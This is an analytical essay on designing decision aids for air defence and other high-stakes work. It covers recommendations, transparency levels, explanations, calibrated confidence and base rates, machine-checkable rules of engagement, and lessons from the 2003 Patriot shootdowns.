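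The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. "Breakdown" also meant that the machine stopped and the person had to do the task by hand. The team counted errors from following bad advice under situation awareness instead. The experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues did not contribute to the figures for breakdowns or awareness. The evidence on wrong advice is therefore separate from the evidence on sudden loss of help, and both point towards keeping people involved in the choice.

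Researchers dispute whether such results apply to real work. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used people with expertise in the task. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special journal issue on the subject, which opened with a critique by David Kaber of North Carolina State University. One of his concerns was that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to Kaber, go further and doubt that such data can be used to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can foresee. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the scheme he helped create and argues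 that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns.

This objection matters for a warship. A captain has colleagues, standing orders and other instruments that might expose a bad recommendation. They might also reinforce it, as happened aboard the Vincennes when several people reported that the aircraft was descending. An experiment with one student at one screen measures neither effect. It is still reasonable to expect some extra harm from wrong recommendations, because working pilots showed it too, but the size of the effect in a laboratory cannot be assumed to hold in a combat information centre.

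### When a recommendation is worth having

Showing the situation is enough only for someone who can work out what to do from it. The TADMUS research found that experienced naval officers usually could. A less experienced person may see that there is ice on the tail without knowing how to respond. Time also matters, and in Rovira and colleagues' experiment, people decided faster with reliable automation than by hand.

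A display of the situation cannot always show people what to do. When two airliners are on a collision course, the right manoeuvre for each depends on what the other is about to do, which neither crew can see. Collision-avoidance computers on the two aircraft therefore coordinate their manoeuvres and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Commands suit this problem unusually well because the crews have only seconds and few actions to choose from, and instruments can measure the positions and speeds that determine the danger. Commands suit air defence less well because an officer, who may have as little time, must also judge a stranger's intentions.

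A person who lacks the time or skill to work out an action usually also lacks the time or skill to check one. Pilots in unfamiliar icing had good reason to want instructions, but they were also among those whom inaccurate information hurt most. The argument that commands are best for beginners and emergencies therefore holds for problems that the machine handles very reliably, but much less well for rare or ambiguous ones.

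The FAA's guidance recommends decision aids for people who face too much information or need to finish a slow task sooner, but advises against them when there is too little time to act on a decision. Aids should provide "data for making judgments rather than commands that the user must execute". For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. It can therefore still make a recommendation, provided that the user is free to reject it. In an emergency, though, a suggestion may differ little from a command in practice, because an officer with ten seconds left has little opportunity to question a suggestion to engage.

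### Designs in between

One compromise is to offer several options. The FAA recommends that an aid reduce the number of options and rank those that remain by priority. Having to choose may keep the person thinking about the situation. But the choice is limited to actions the machine has considered, and the top item in a ranked list works much like a single recommendation. Rovira and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a list to solve the problem, since wrong advice did more harm with all three of their recommending aids, including those that offered more than one option.

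Another compromise is to show the action together with the facts that justify it, as the response manager in the TADMUS prototype did. It drew each action in the ship's plans as a bar on a scale of distance. The bar ran from the earliest point at which the action would be effective to the latest. A pointer moved along the scale with the selected aircraft, and colours distinguished the actions the crew had taken from those that remained. An officer could see both that the plan included jamming and that the aircraft had just come within the range at which jamming would work. Hutchins and colleagues wanted the panel to assist officers by keeping track of actions, without reducing them to following a checklist.

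However, the pointer on this panel showed only why an action was timely, not whether it was right for the aircraft. An officer who had mistaken an airliner for a fighter would have seen accurate ranges for the wrong set of actions. To catch that mistake, he would have needed the evidence about the aircraft's identity, which was on another panel.

Even so, some context seems to be better than none. In an experiment on reassigning surveillance assets, 17 people planned by hand, with a recommendation, or with a recommendation plus contextual information. The recommendations were right 80% of the time. People covered more of what they needed to watch with a correct recommendation than they did by hand. They performed worse when the recommendation was wrong, but the contextual information reduced the loss.

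Designers can also vary the help according to workload, an approach called adaptive automation. A system might show an operator only the situation in quiet periods and add recommendations when tracks multiply. The FAA recommends giving the most help when workload is highest, and proposes triggering it when the user is ignoring a critical amount of information. It also warns against switching unexpectedly. With command displays, however, the recommendations would appear just when the operator was least able to check them, after a quiet period without any.

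With a critiquing system, or critic, the person chooses an action first, and the machine comments if it finds a problem. Aboard the Vincennes, a critic could have compared the intention to fire with the recorded track and displayed a short warning that the aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off. An officer using a critic has already had to form his own view, so he can compare it with the machine's comment. If the machine finds no problem, he loses no time reading advice.

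Critics also have weaknesses. An officer may make an error of omission by taking a critic's silence as approval when it has failed to detect a problem. An objection that arrives after he has decided may come too late to act on, or he may dismiss it because he has already committed himself. A critic also needs his plan as input, so he must enter it or the software must infer it from his actions. In the 1990s Guerlain and colleagues tested a critic with blood-bank technologists, who had to work out which antibodies were in a sample. Those who used the critic made fewer errors than those who worked without it. This is good evidence that a critic can help skilled people, but it does not show that a critic works better than a recommendation.

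More recently, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, tried many of these forms of help side by side for decisions about treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give, whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure, and when to remove excess fluid. Each treatment carries risks, and guidelines cannot settle every case. Researchers had already built several systems that recommend a treatment plan, but no hospital had adopted them, partly because of concerns about bias and partly because the advice did not fit how experts make these decisions.

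The team designed eight kinds of machine-generated information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and a recommended plan. After observing and interviewing six intensive-care teams, the researchers asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they decided on difficult cases using several displays. One display resembled a critic. The physician selected a plan, and the software estimated the patient's risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan and showed how often doctors had chosen the plan for similar patients. The physician could then try another plan and compare the results. The software did not flag a bad choice as a true critic would, so the physician had to notice the problem in the figures.

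Some information helped the physicians resolve contradictions in a case, some led them to consider alternatives, and some pushed them towards a particular plan. They valued information that dealt with the part of the decision they were working on and added to what they knew. A think-aloud study can show how information enters a doctor's reasoning, but not which display would save more patients. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend concentrating machine help on decisions that leave doctors the most discretion. They argue that conventional tools may be most accurate in straightforward cases, where experts need them least.

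## Showing reasons, evidence and uncertainty

Whether a machine describes a situation or recommends an action, its user has to decide whether to believe each output. Knowing that the machine is right 80% of the time does not help the user tell which outputs are wrong. Designers therefore attach further information to the output. The table shows what such information could look like for the "F-14" label on Flight 655.

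| Information attached | What it could have been for the "F-14" label |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | One Mode II reply; take-off from an airfield that also housed fighters |
| Evidence against | A steady climb; no radar signals from the aircraft |
| Source and age | A colleague's reading of one indicator, at 06:50 |
| Assumption | The reply came from the aircraft he had selected |
| Confidence | The share of earlier labels of this kind that proved right |
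| What would change the assessment | A repeat query that brings back only Mode III |

The crew did make such a query, but the label stayed. If the display had listed the query beside the label as a test that could undermine it, the crew would have been more likely to connect the two.

The TADMUS prototype's "basis for assessment" panel covered evidence and assumptions. Hutchins and colleagues expected it to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of noticing facts that support a belief and overlooking those that do not. They cited a 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin, in which Army intelligence analysts showed less of this bias when their displays marked uncertainty about where enemy units were. But six entries per track are too many for a crisis, so designers also need to know which entries are worth showing.

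### Three levels of transparency

The best-known attempt to sort this information is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It deals with agents, meaning software or robots that plan and act with some independence, and defines transparency as how well an interface lets the operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Its model sets out what the operator needs to know about the agent for each of the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting).

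Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcome it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in the forecast.

Level 2 can be shown with graphics instead of text. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell for controlling several unmanned vehicles, the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon it could reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. An operator who wonders why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle can see from its large, faint icon that it could arrive soon but is poorly equipped for the task.

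Unlike the steps of situation awareness, these levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues argue that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected result, without the reasons. This shortcut would be useful to an air-defence crew, but the main experiments on the model did not test it because they added the levels in order.

An operator who learns more about an unreliable machine ought to trust it less, so the model does not aim to increase trust in machines. Chen and colleagues therefore judge a display separately on whether people accept correct advice and whether they reject wrong advice. They also count cases in which the operator rightly rejects the machine's plan but replaces it with another bad one.

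### What happened when researchers added levels

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a main plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions with the basic plans, eight with reasons added, and eight with reasons, projected outcomes and uncertainty. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions because it had not allowed for outside information such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

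Participants chose more accurately as the levels increased, and did best with all three. They were better at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Their workload and response time did not increase.

However, the kind of error in this experiment favoured transparency, because the participants had information that the software lacked. If the software's stated reason for picking a vehicle is speed, and the commander has asked for a quiet approach, the operator can see the conflict. But if the software misinterprets sensor data, its reasons will rest on the same error and may look sound. Mercado's result is good evidence for showing reasons to people who have independent knowledge, but much weaker evidence for showing them to people who have only the software's information.

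Later experiments confirmed the gain in accuracy, but they also found that the extra information can slow people down. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 review of several of these experiments, describes a replication by Stowers and colleagues that separated uncertainty from the other projections. Participants again performed best when the screen showed all the information, and their workload did not rise, but they took longer to respond. In a separate experiment, Helldin and colleagues showed operators how accurate the sensors were and how uncertain the results were. The operators classified targets better, but more slowly and with more effort.

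Most of these studies tested students or other people with no experience of the task. One experiment with professionals asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. They understood the situation better when the system showed more information, and their workload did not increase, but they needed more time to understand its plans when it also showed its reasoning. The extra time is probably worthwhile when a navigator has several minutes, but may be too long when there are only 30 seconds.

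Adding more information can cancel the benefit of giving reasons. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy with the help of software that recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and how long ago it was reported, such as "1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, those who saw only the reason made better choices and were less likely to accept bad advice without checking. Those who also saw the report's age did about as badly as those given no reason, and both of these groups reported more trust in the software than the group that saw only the reason.

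This result is awkward because an officer plainly ought to know how old a report is. The 2018 review attributes it to ambiguity. An hour-old fog report could mean that the fog had cleared or that it had settled in, and participants couldn't tell which. Adding how long fog usually lasts in that area might have helped, but the experiment did not test this. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and giving reasons brought little general benefit. The reasons seemed to hurt the performance of people who had said they tended to trust automation without checking.

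In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies of this kind for Australia's defence research organisation. Showing reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes reduced it. Findings on trust and ease of use conflicted. In the experiments by Stowers and colleagues, people performed better when the display included uncertainty but rated it as less usable, so a design team that relied on users' opinions would have removed information that helped them.

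### Whether explanations persuade or help people check

Outside the military, many researchers doubt that explanations help people catch errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law-school admission test questions, with advice from software that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further, because explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

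Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose software answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. They gain 8 points of accuracy from accepting more correct answers and lose 2 from accepting more wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by 6 points, although they have become worse at spotting errors. An organisation that relies on a person to stop the machine's mistakes should therefore measure how often people accept wrong advice, separately from how often they decide correctly.

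*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that explanations often fail because people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, and skip the check when it takes too much effort. In five studies with 731 participants, a simulated AI suggested the exit from a maze. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI also marked its route, since following a marked route is much quicker than solving the maze. This advantage disappeared when the explanations were hard to understand. People also checked more when they could earn more for a correct answer.

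The two sets of results are compatible. If software highlights the words "slow" and "dull" in a review, the reader learns what influenced its answer but still has to read the review to know whether the answer is right. A marked route lets the reader check the answer directly. The track profile on a warship does the same, because an officer who sees "descending" beside a rising line knows at once that something is wrong. Telling him that altitude contributed 40% to a threat score gives him nothing to check. Fluent prose from a language model can also sound convincing without giving the reader a way to check the answer.

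The comparison with a maze is limited because a display, unlike a maze, doesn't contain everything needed to check the answer. It can't show a pilot's intentions. An explanation can make it easier to check that an aircraft is climbing or that a report is an hour old, but concluding from those facts that the aircraft is hostile still requires judgement.

Military targeting raises a different problem, algorithm aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports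 that more detailed information eliminated this gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanatory features led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

This is the largest experiment on the question with military participants, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence that explanations improve targeting. Equal approval rates show that the machine's involvement no longer made participants more reluctant to approve a target, but not that they had become better at telling a sound target from a mistaken one. If the machine was less reliable than the human officers, some of their reluctance would have been justified. The University of Haifa's *The Use of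 Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* also describes the project as an experimental survey, and people answering a survey can weigh each case without a queue of others waiting. Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study.

Sivaraman and colleagues, whose sepsis displays the previous section described, think researchers have focused too much on whether people accept or reject a recommendation. They would rather give an expert separate pieces of information that are useful in themselves. Their software drew this information from the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. It made no recommendation about the physician's chosen plan if fewer than 10 of those patients had received it. A physician can check an unusual blood result against the patient's chart, but can't easily check whether the 100 patients really were similar, since the software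 chose them.

On balance, the sceptics are right about explanations that only describe what influenced the machine. Results were better when the operator could compare the reasons with something else, either the commander's intent in Mercado's missions or the walls of the maze. For any proposed explanation, a designer can therefore ask what an operator would check to find out that it was wrong, and how many seconds that would take.

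### Calibration

The reasons shown to an operator do not always reveal an error, so the operator may also need to know how likely the machine is to be right. A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the machine is right. If a system labels 100 contacts "hostile, 90% confident", about 90 of them should be hostile. If only 70 are, the system is overconfident.

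Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 1% of all contacts are hostile, a program that gives every contact a "1% chance of being hostile" is perfectly calibrated but does not help an officer choose between them. The system also has to give high probabilities to dangerous contacts and low ones to harmless contacts. Because engineers check calibration against past cases, a system calibrated on peacetime traffic may be badly wrong in a war, when civilian flights stop and enemies change their behaviour.

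People can use confidence figures that vary from case to case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied 30 instructor pilots dealing with aircraft icing in a simulator. All knew how reliable their decision aid was overall, and half also saw a changing confidence figure for its current judgement. The pilots who saw this figure stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

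A coarser indication of confidence helped less in another experiment, where automated advice came with a note that the machine was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the note showed lower confidence, participants rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice and took longer. Overall, they performed no better than people without the note. Low confidence is a reason to check the advice, but people who have no way of checking can only avoid more wrong advice by also rejecting more correct advice.

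### Why "95% accurate" misleads

Confidence figures are especially easy to misread when the thing they warn of is rare. Consider 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile, and a classifier (software that sorts contacts into hostile and harmless) that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. On average it raises an alarm for 9.5 of the 10 hostile contacts. It also raises one for 5% of the 990 harmless contacts, which is 49.5. That makes 59 alarms, of which 9.5 are real:

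Chance that an alarm is real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) = 16%

The 95% in "HOSTILE: 95% accurate" is the share of hostile contacts that set off an alarm, but an officer will naturally read it as the chance that this contact is hostile. That chance is the share of alarms that come from hostile contacts, which depends on the base rate, or how common hostile contacts are. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because if only 1% of contacts are hostile, a program that never raises an alarm will be right 99% of the time and miss every attack.

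The next table keeps the same classifier and changes only the base rate.

| Hostile contacts per 1,000 | Alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 | 0.95 | 2% |
| 10 | 59 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 95% |

The officer takes "95% accurate" to mean that a contact with this alarm has a 95% chance of being hostile, which is true only if half of all contacts are hostile. A better message would be "Possibly hostile. About 1 in 6 contacts with this alarm is hostile, if 1 in 100 contacts in this area is." The message should include the assumed base rate because it is usually an estimate. If new intelligence suggests that 1 in 10 contacts is hostile, the officer should be able to change the assumption and see the probability rise to 68%.

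A 16% chance that a contact is hostile is still 16 times the chance before the alarm, and is reason enough to query it, warn it or send an aircraft to look. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only about 1 in 1,900 contacts without one is hostile.

Odds make it easier to see how further evidence changes a probability. Before the alarm, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 99. An alarm is 19 times as likely from a hostile contact as from a harmless one (95% against 5%), so it changes the odds to 19 to 99. If a second classifier of the same quality also raises an alarm, the odds become 361 to 99, a chance of 78%. This result holds only if the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. When both rely on the same transponder reply, the second alarm adds little or no evidence. Aboard the Vincennes, every mention of an F-14 went back to one reading on one indicator.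 A display that shows where each item came from can keep people from counting the same evidence twice.

Small differences near 100% also matter more than they appear to. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight but increases the odds about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. In the example with 10 hostile contacts, a classifier that was right 99% of the time on both hostile and non-hostile contacts would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 16% to 50%.

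### Ways to draw uncertainty

Research has not found one best way to show uncertainty. In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people handled problems like the one above better when they received counts, such as "10 out of 1,000", instead of probabilities. In 1999, Griffin and Buehler found that counts did not correct such errors. Erev and colleagues found that people betting on basketball games sometimes chose better with verbal descriptions than with numerical probabilities, although readers can differ widely over what a word like "likely" means. After reviewing this work, Chen and colleagues recommended ranges or confidence limits over single probabilities, and pictures over numbers when people need to compare uncertainties.

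An air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues supports the use of ranges. They used colours and symbols to show how much an aircraft's measured speed and heading might vary. This helped participants more than the automated system's single probability estimate, even when the system also showed the logic behind it. Ranges may have helped more because they show which measurement is uncertain, while a single probability combines the uncertainty from all of them. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

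A dot display can show the range of possible outcomes and let people work out a probability by counting. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide when to leave for a bus. One display drew 50 dots along a time scale, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. If 5 of the 50 dots fell before the time a person would reach the stop, that person had a 10% chance of missing the bus. People with this display earned 97% of the best possible payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Text was less dependable because its effect varied with the probability it expressed. The same kind of display could show when an aircraft will come within missile range, but air defence is more stressful than catching a bus, and the experiment did not test people under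 threat.

Colour is quicker to read but less exact. Rovira and colleagues marked the information behind a scheduling aid green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which fell as the information aged and in bad weather. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who saw the colours. This suggests that colour is a better way to show a report's age than the bare "1 hour" that confused Wright's participants, because it shows the operator what the age implies. But it hides the designer's decision about when a report becomes unreliable.

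A display can compress evidence too much. De Visser and colleagues packed five kinds of evidence about risk and trust, including missing information and disagreement between sources, into a single icon. Chen and colleagues objected that operators would have to memorise too many combinations, and that icons with different meanings could look almost the same.

Wording can change a decision even when the probabilities stay the same. People tend to take more risks when choosing between losses than when choosing between gains. For this reason, Chen and colleagues advise military designers to show the chance of mission success instead of the chance of failure. This advice is open to question, because a designer who picks the more cautious wording is steering the commander as well as informing him. For the classifier's alarm, "1 in 6 is hostile" draws attention to the danger to the ship and "5 in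 6 are harmless" to the danger of killing civilians, but six dots with one filled in would show both.

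## What operators must know of the rules of engagement, and what a machine can show

An officer who knows that an alarm has a 16% chance of being real must also know what his orders let him do about it. Those orders may allow him to query an aircraft by radio at once but require a superior's approval before he fires. Commanders write rules of engagement for a particular operation and change them as it goes on, so an operator needs to know which rules apply today and which of them his display already takes into account.

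### What the rules contain

The unclassified 2005 version of the US military's standing rules of engagement starts from self-defence. A commander has the right and the duty to defend his unit against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) and hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). "Imminent" does not have to mean immediate, so he may fire before the other side does. He may use only as much force as the threat requires, and should give a warning first if there is time.

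A senior authority can also declare an enemy force hostile. Troops may then attack that force once they have identified it, even if it isn't threatening anyone. This usually makes an officer's decision easier, because he mainly has to establish who is in front of him rather than judge what a stranger is about to do.

Other rules set limits for the operation. They define zones where a unit may operate or use force, and specify which warnings it must give and at what distance. They may forbid certain weapons or restrict their use near towns. They also specify who may approve each step, so a captain who can fire on his own authority to save his ship may need permission from headquarters to strike a target on land.

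In simplified form, an officer may fire if either of these is true:

- Someone has committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent, and force is necessary and proportionate.
- The target belongs to a declared enemy, the officer has identified it, the attack is lawful, and the conditions on zone, warning, weapon and authority are all met.

The "either" matters in display design because software that checks only the second route could display "not permitted: no warning given" while a missile is on its way to the ship. It would be better to show the warning as outstanding and leave the officer free to act in self-defence. Software can also make the opposite mistake, because an aircraft may be inside the zone, within range and silent after three warnings without its pilot having any hostile intent.

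### What a machine can check

| Rule | What software can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Whether the track's position is inside a boundary | Whether this is the right track |
| Warning | When the crew sent it, and on which frequency | Whether the pilot heard and understood it |
| Weapon limits | Range, and whether the rules permit the weapon | Whether another weapon would do less harm |
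| Authority | Whether the right person has recorded an approval | Whether the situation is still the one he approved |
| Hostile intent | Course, speed, altitude and radar signals | What the pilot means to do |
| Proportionality | Likely blast area and number of people in it | Whether the harm is justified |

The first four rules suit a machine because each has a yes-or-no answer that follows from recorded data. But the quality of the answers depends on the records. A log aboard the Vincennes would have correctly shown that the crew had warned Flight 655 several times, but not whether the airliner's pilots knew the warnings were meant for them.

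An officer infers hostile intent from indicators, and the same indicators can fit either a fighter or an airliner. A display can list them, as the TADMUS evidence panel did. If it also prints "hostile intent", it supplies the conclusion on which the right to fire depends.

Proportionality has two meanings, and neither can be decided by measurement alone. In self-defence, it limits force to what will end the threat. In the law of war, it forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but there is no common unit for weighing their lives against the value of destroying a radar. Commanders have sometimes set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. A machine can compare its estimate with that number to show whether an officer needs that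 approval, but an attack below the number can still be unlawful.

### A panel for forgotten actions

The TADMUS response manager dealt with the rules that a machine can check. In earlier experiments, Hutchins and colleagues found that most of the documented errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures or to follow the rules of engagement. They attributed many of these to workload, because the scenarios were deliberately busy, ambiguous and rushed.

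The number of possible actions helps explain why officers lost count. For each aircraft, the team might have to verify whose airspace it was in, warn it, illuminate it with radar, carry out electronic measures, ready the ship's defences and report to the battle group commander. With six actions for each of a dozen aircraft of interest, the officer had 72 items to track, as well as each aircraft's response.

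The panel used colour to mark the actions already taken, and its bars showed the earliest and latest points at which each action would be effective. If the pointer for the selected aircraft had not reached a bar, the action could wait. If it was inside the bar, the action would be effective, and if it had passed the bar, it was too late. The panel covered only one aircraft at a time, so a priority list elsewhere on the screen showed the next action due for each of the others.

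Teams with the whole prototype were more likely to take defensive measures in time, though the experiment did not isolate this panel's effect. The panel's bars showed when an action would be effective, which is not always when the rules allow it. Rules of engagement require some actions, permit others, and forbid others for the time being. If the display gives all three the same bar and the same "not done" colour, an officer may feel pressed to take an optional and provocative step, such as illuminating an aircraft, just to clear the list.

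### When the rules forbid a warning

Johnston and colleagues describe a case from naval training in which this difference matters. The rules require the crew to verify that an approaching aircraft has left its own country's airspace before they warn it. In narrow waters such as the Persian Gulf, the aircraft is often close enough to fire at the ship before it leaves that airspace. Inexperienced students often handled this situation badly.

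In an invented example, a ship is 32 nautical miles from a coast whose territorial airspace extends 12 miles out to sea. An aircraft flies straight towards the ship at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, and may carry a missile with a range of 36 miles.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Time (minutes) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0:00 | The aircraft is close enough to fire |
| 32 | 0:30 | It crosses the coast |
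| 20 | 2:00 | It leaves territorial airspace, and the crew may warn it |
| 12 | 3:00 | A warning after this point leaves the pilot no time to turn away |

The ship is in danger for two minutes before the crew may give a warning:

Time in danger before a warning = (missile range − distance from ship to edge of airspace) / speed = (36 − 20) / 8 = 2 minutes

The crew then has one minute in which a warning is both allowed and useful. If the aircraft flew twice as fast, the crew would have 30 seconds.

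The rule exists because pilots have every right to fly in their own country's airspace, and a foreign warship that warned off each departing flight would soon provoke someone. The rule still allows self-defence, so the captain could fire back if the aircraft fired while over land. But being within range only gives an aircraft the capability to attack, and the display would show the same table for an airliner on the same path if it assumed the worst about the airliner's weapons.

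A display could split the warning bar into two parts, one for "useful but not yet allowed" and one for "useful and allowed". It could also list what the crew may do during the first two minutes, such as listening for radar signals, readying defences and reporting to the commander. Without that list, an officer might take the ban on warnings as an order to wait, or feel that firing is the only option.

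The calculation is even more useful before the aircraft takes off. If the ship moved 16 miles further out, the aircraft would leave its airspace just as it came within range, and the two minutes would disappear. At 30 knots that move takes 32 minutes, so the captain has to make it in advance. In some positions, the rule would permit a warning only when it was too late to work. Software can find these positions from a chart, while there is still time to move the ship or ask for a different rule.

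Johnston and colleagues also planned to use the display after a training scenario ended. An instructor could replay the scenario, pause it when the rule and the danger conflicted, and ask the team how they would handle it next time. The rest of the team could also see what information the two senior officers had on their screens, and so learn what to pass on by voice.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

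With the response manager, the officer still judged what was hostile. The Patriot, an American ground-based system that fires at aircraft and missiles, automates more of that judgement. Its computer classifies each tracked object by its flight path and other data, and the system can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen.

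The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the battery crew's screen therefore showed a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

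The board found fault with the computer's criteria and the rules of engagement, not just with the people at the console. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The board thought that they should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

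Training made the error more likely. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training this crew had completed focused on generic threats and gave too little attention to false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them a returning aircraft.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A "missile inbound" warning alone does not show whether a crew has five seconds left or forty. A bar like those in the response manager could have shown how long the crew could wait and still fire in time to protect the battery. Waiting would still have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

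On 2 April, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that nobody ordered the battery to fire. A headquarters told it to bring its launchers to "ready" so that it could respond if necessary. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired when the launchers became ready.

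The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in a January 2005 report. It judged the system a substantial success against Iraq's ballistic missiles. But it found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software. The board said this approach suited heavy missile attacks, which never came. Iraq fired nine missiles that threatened defended areas, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control and called for changes to the software, displays and training.

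Those two figures show how hard classification was. If a computer had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms during the war, nearly as many as there were real missiles. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost half the time.

### Rules written into software

The Patriot's classification criteria worked much like an order to treat any object as a missile if it had a certain speed and path and did not answer a query. The crew's written rules allowed them to defend themselves against missiles. Changing the criteria would have changed which aircraft the crew could fire at, even if the written rules stayed the same.

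A confidence threshold works the same way. Suppose a system recommends firing whenever the probability that a contact is a missile exceeds some figure. Let F stand for the harm of shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft and M for the harm of letting a missile through. If the only choices are to fire now or never, firing does less expected harm when the probability is above:

Threshold = F / (F + M)

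If the two outcomes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as the other outcome, the threshold is 90%. An engineer who chooses 90% because it worked well in tests has therefore weighed lives against each other, perhaps without noticing. When a crew can wait and learn more, the threshold for firing immediately should usually be higher.

The same setting can also amount to a different rule when the traffic changes. Suppose engineers prepare a system for a heavy attack, in which half of all fast, approaching contacts are missiles. Evidence that makes a contact 90% likely to be a missile in such an attack makes it only 8% likely when one of these contacts in 100 is a missile. Unless someone updates the assumed share of missiles, the screen will still show 90%.

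An automatic-engagement setting determines who may authorise force, because a commander who switches it on approves in advance every shot at a contact that meets the criteria. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because people choose to let it act alone. One example is the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril. It can apparently carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve the strike.

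The commander with authority over the rules of engagement should therefore set these values, with a lawyer's advice. Engineers are poorly placed to decide how much risk to friendly pilots is acceptable, and a crew under attack has no time to. A crew should be able to switch to a stricter setting at once, but should need permission for a looser one. The screen should always show the current setting, its limits and its expiry time. In the F/A-18 shootdown, as Scharre describes it, a line reading "automatic fire: on" beside the launcher controls could have shown the crew what "ready" would do.

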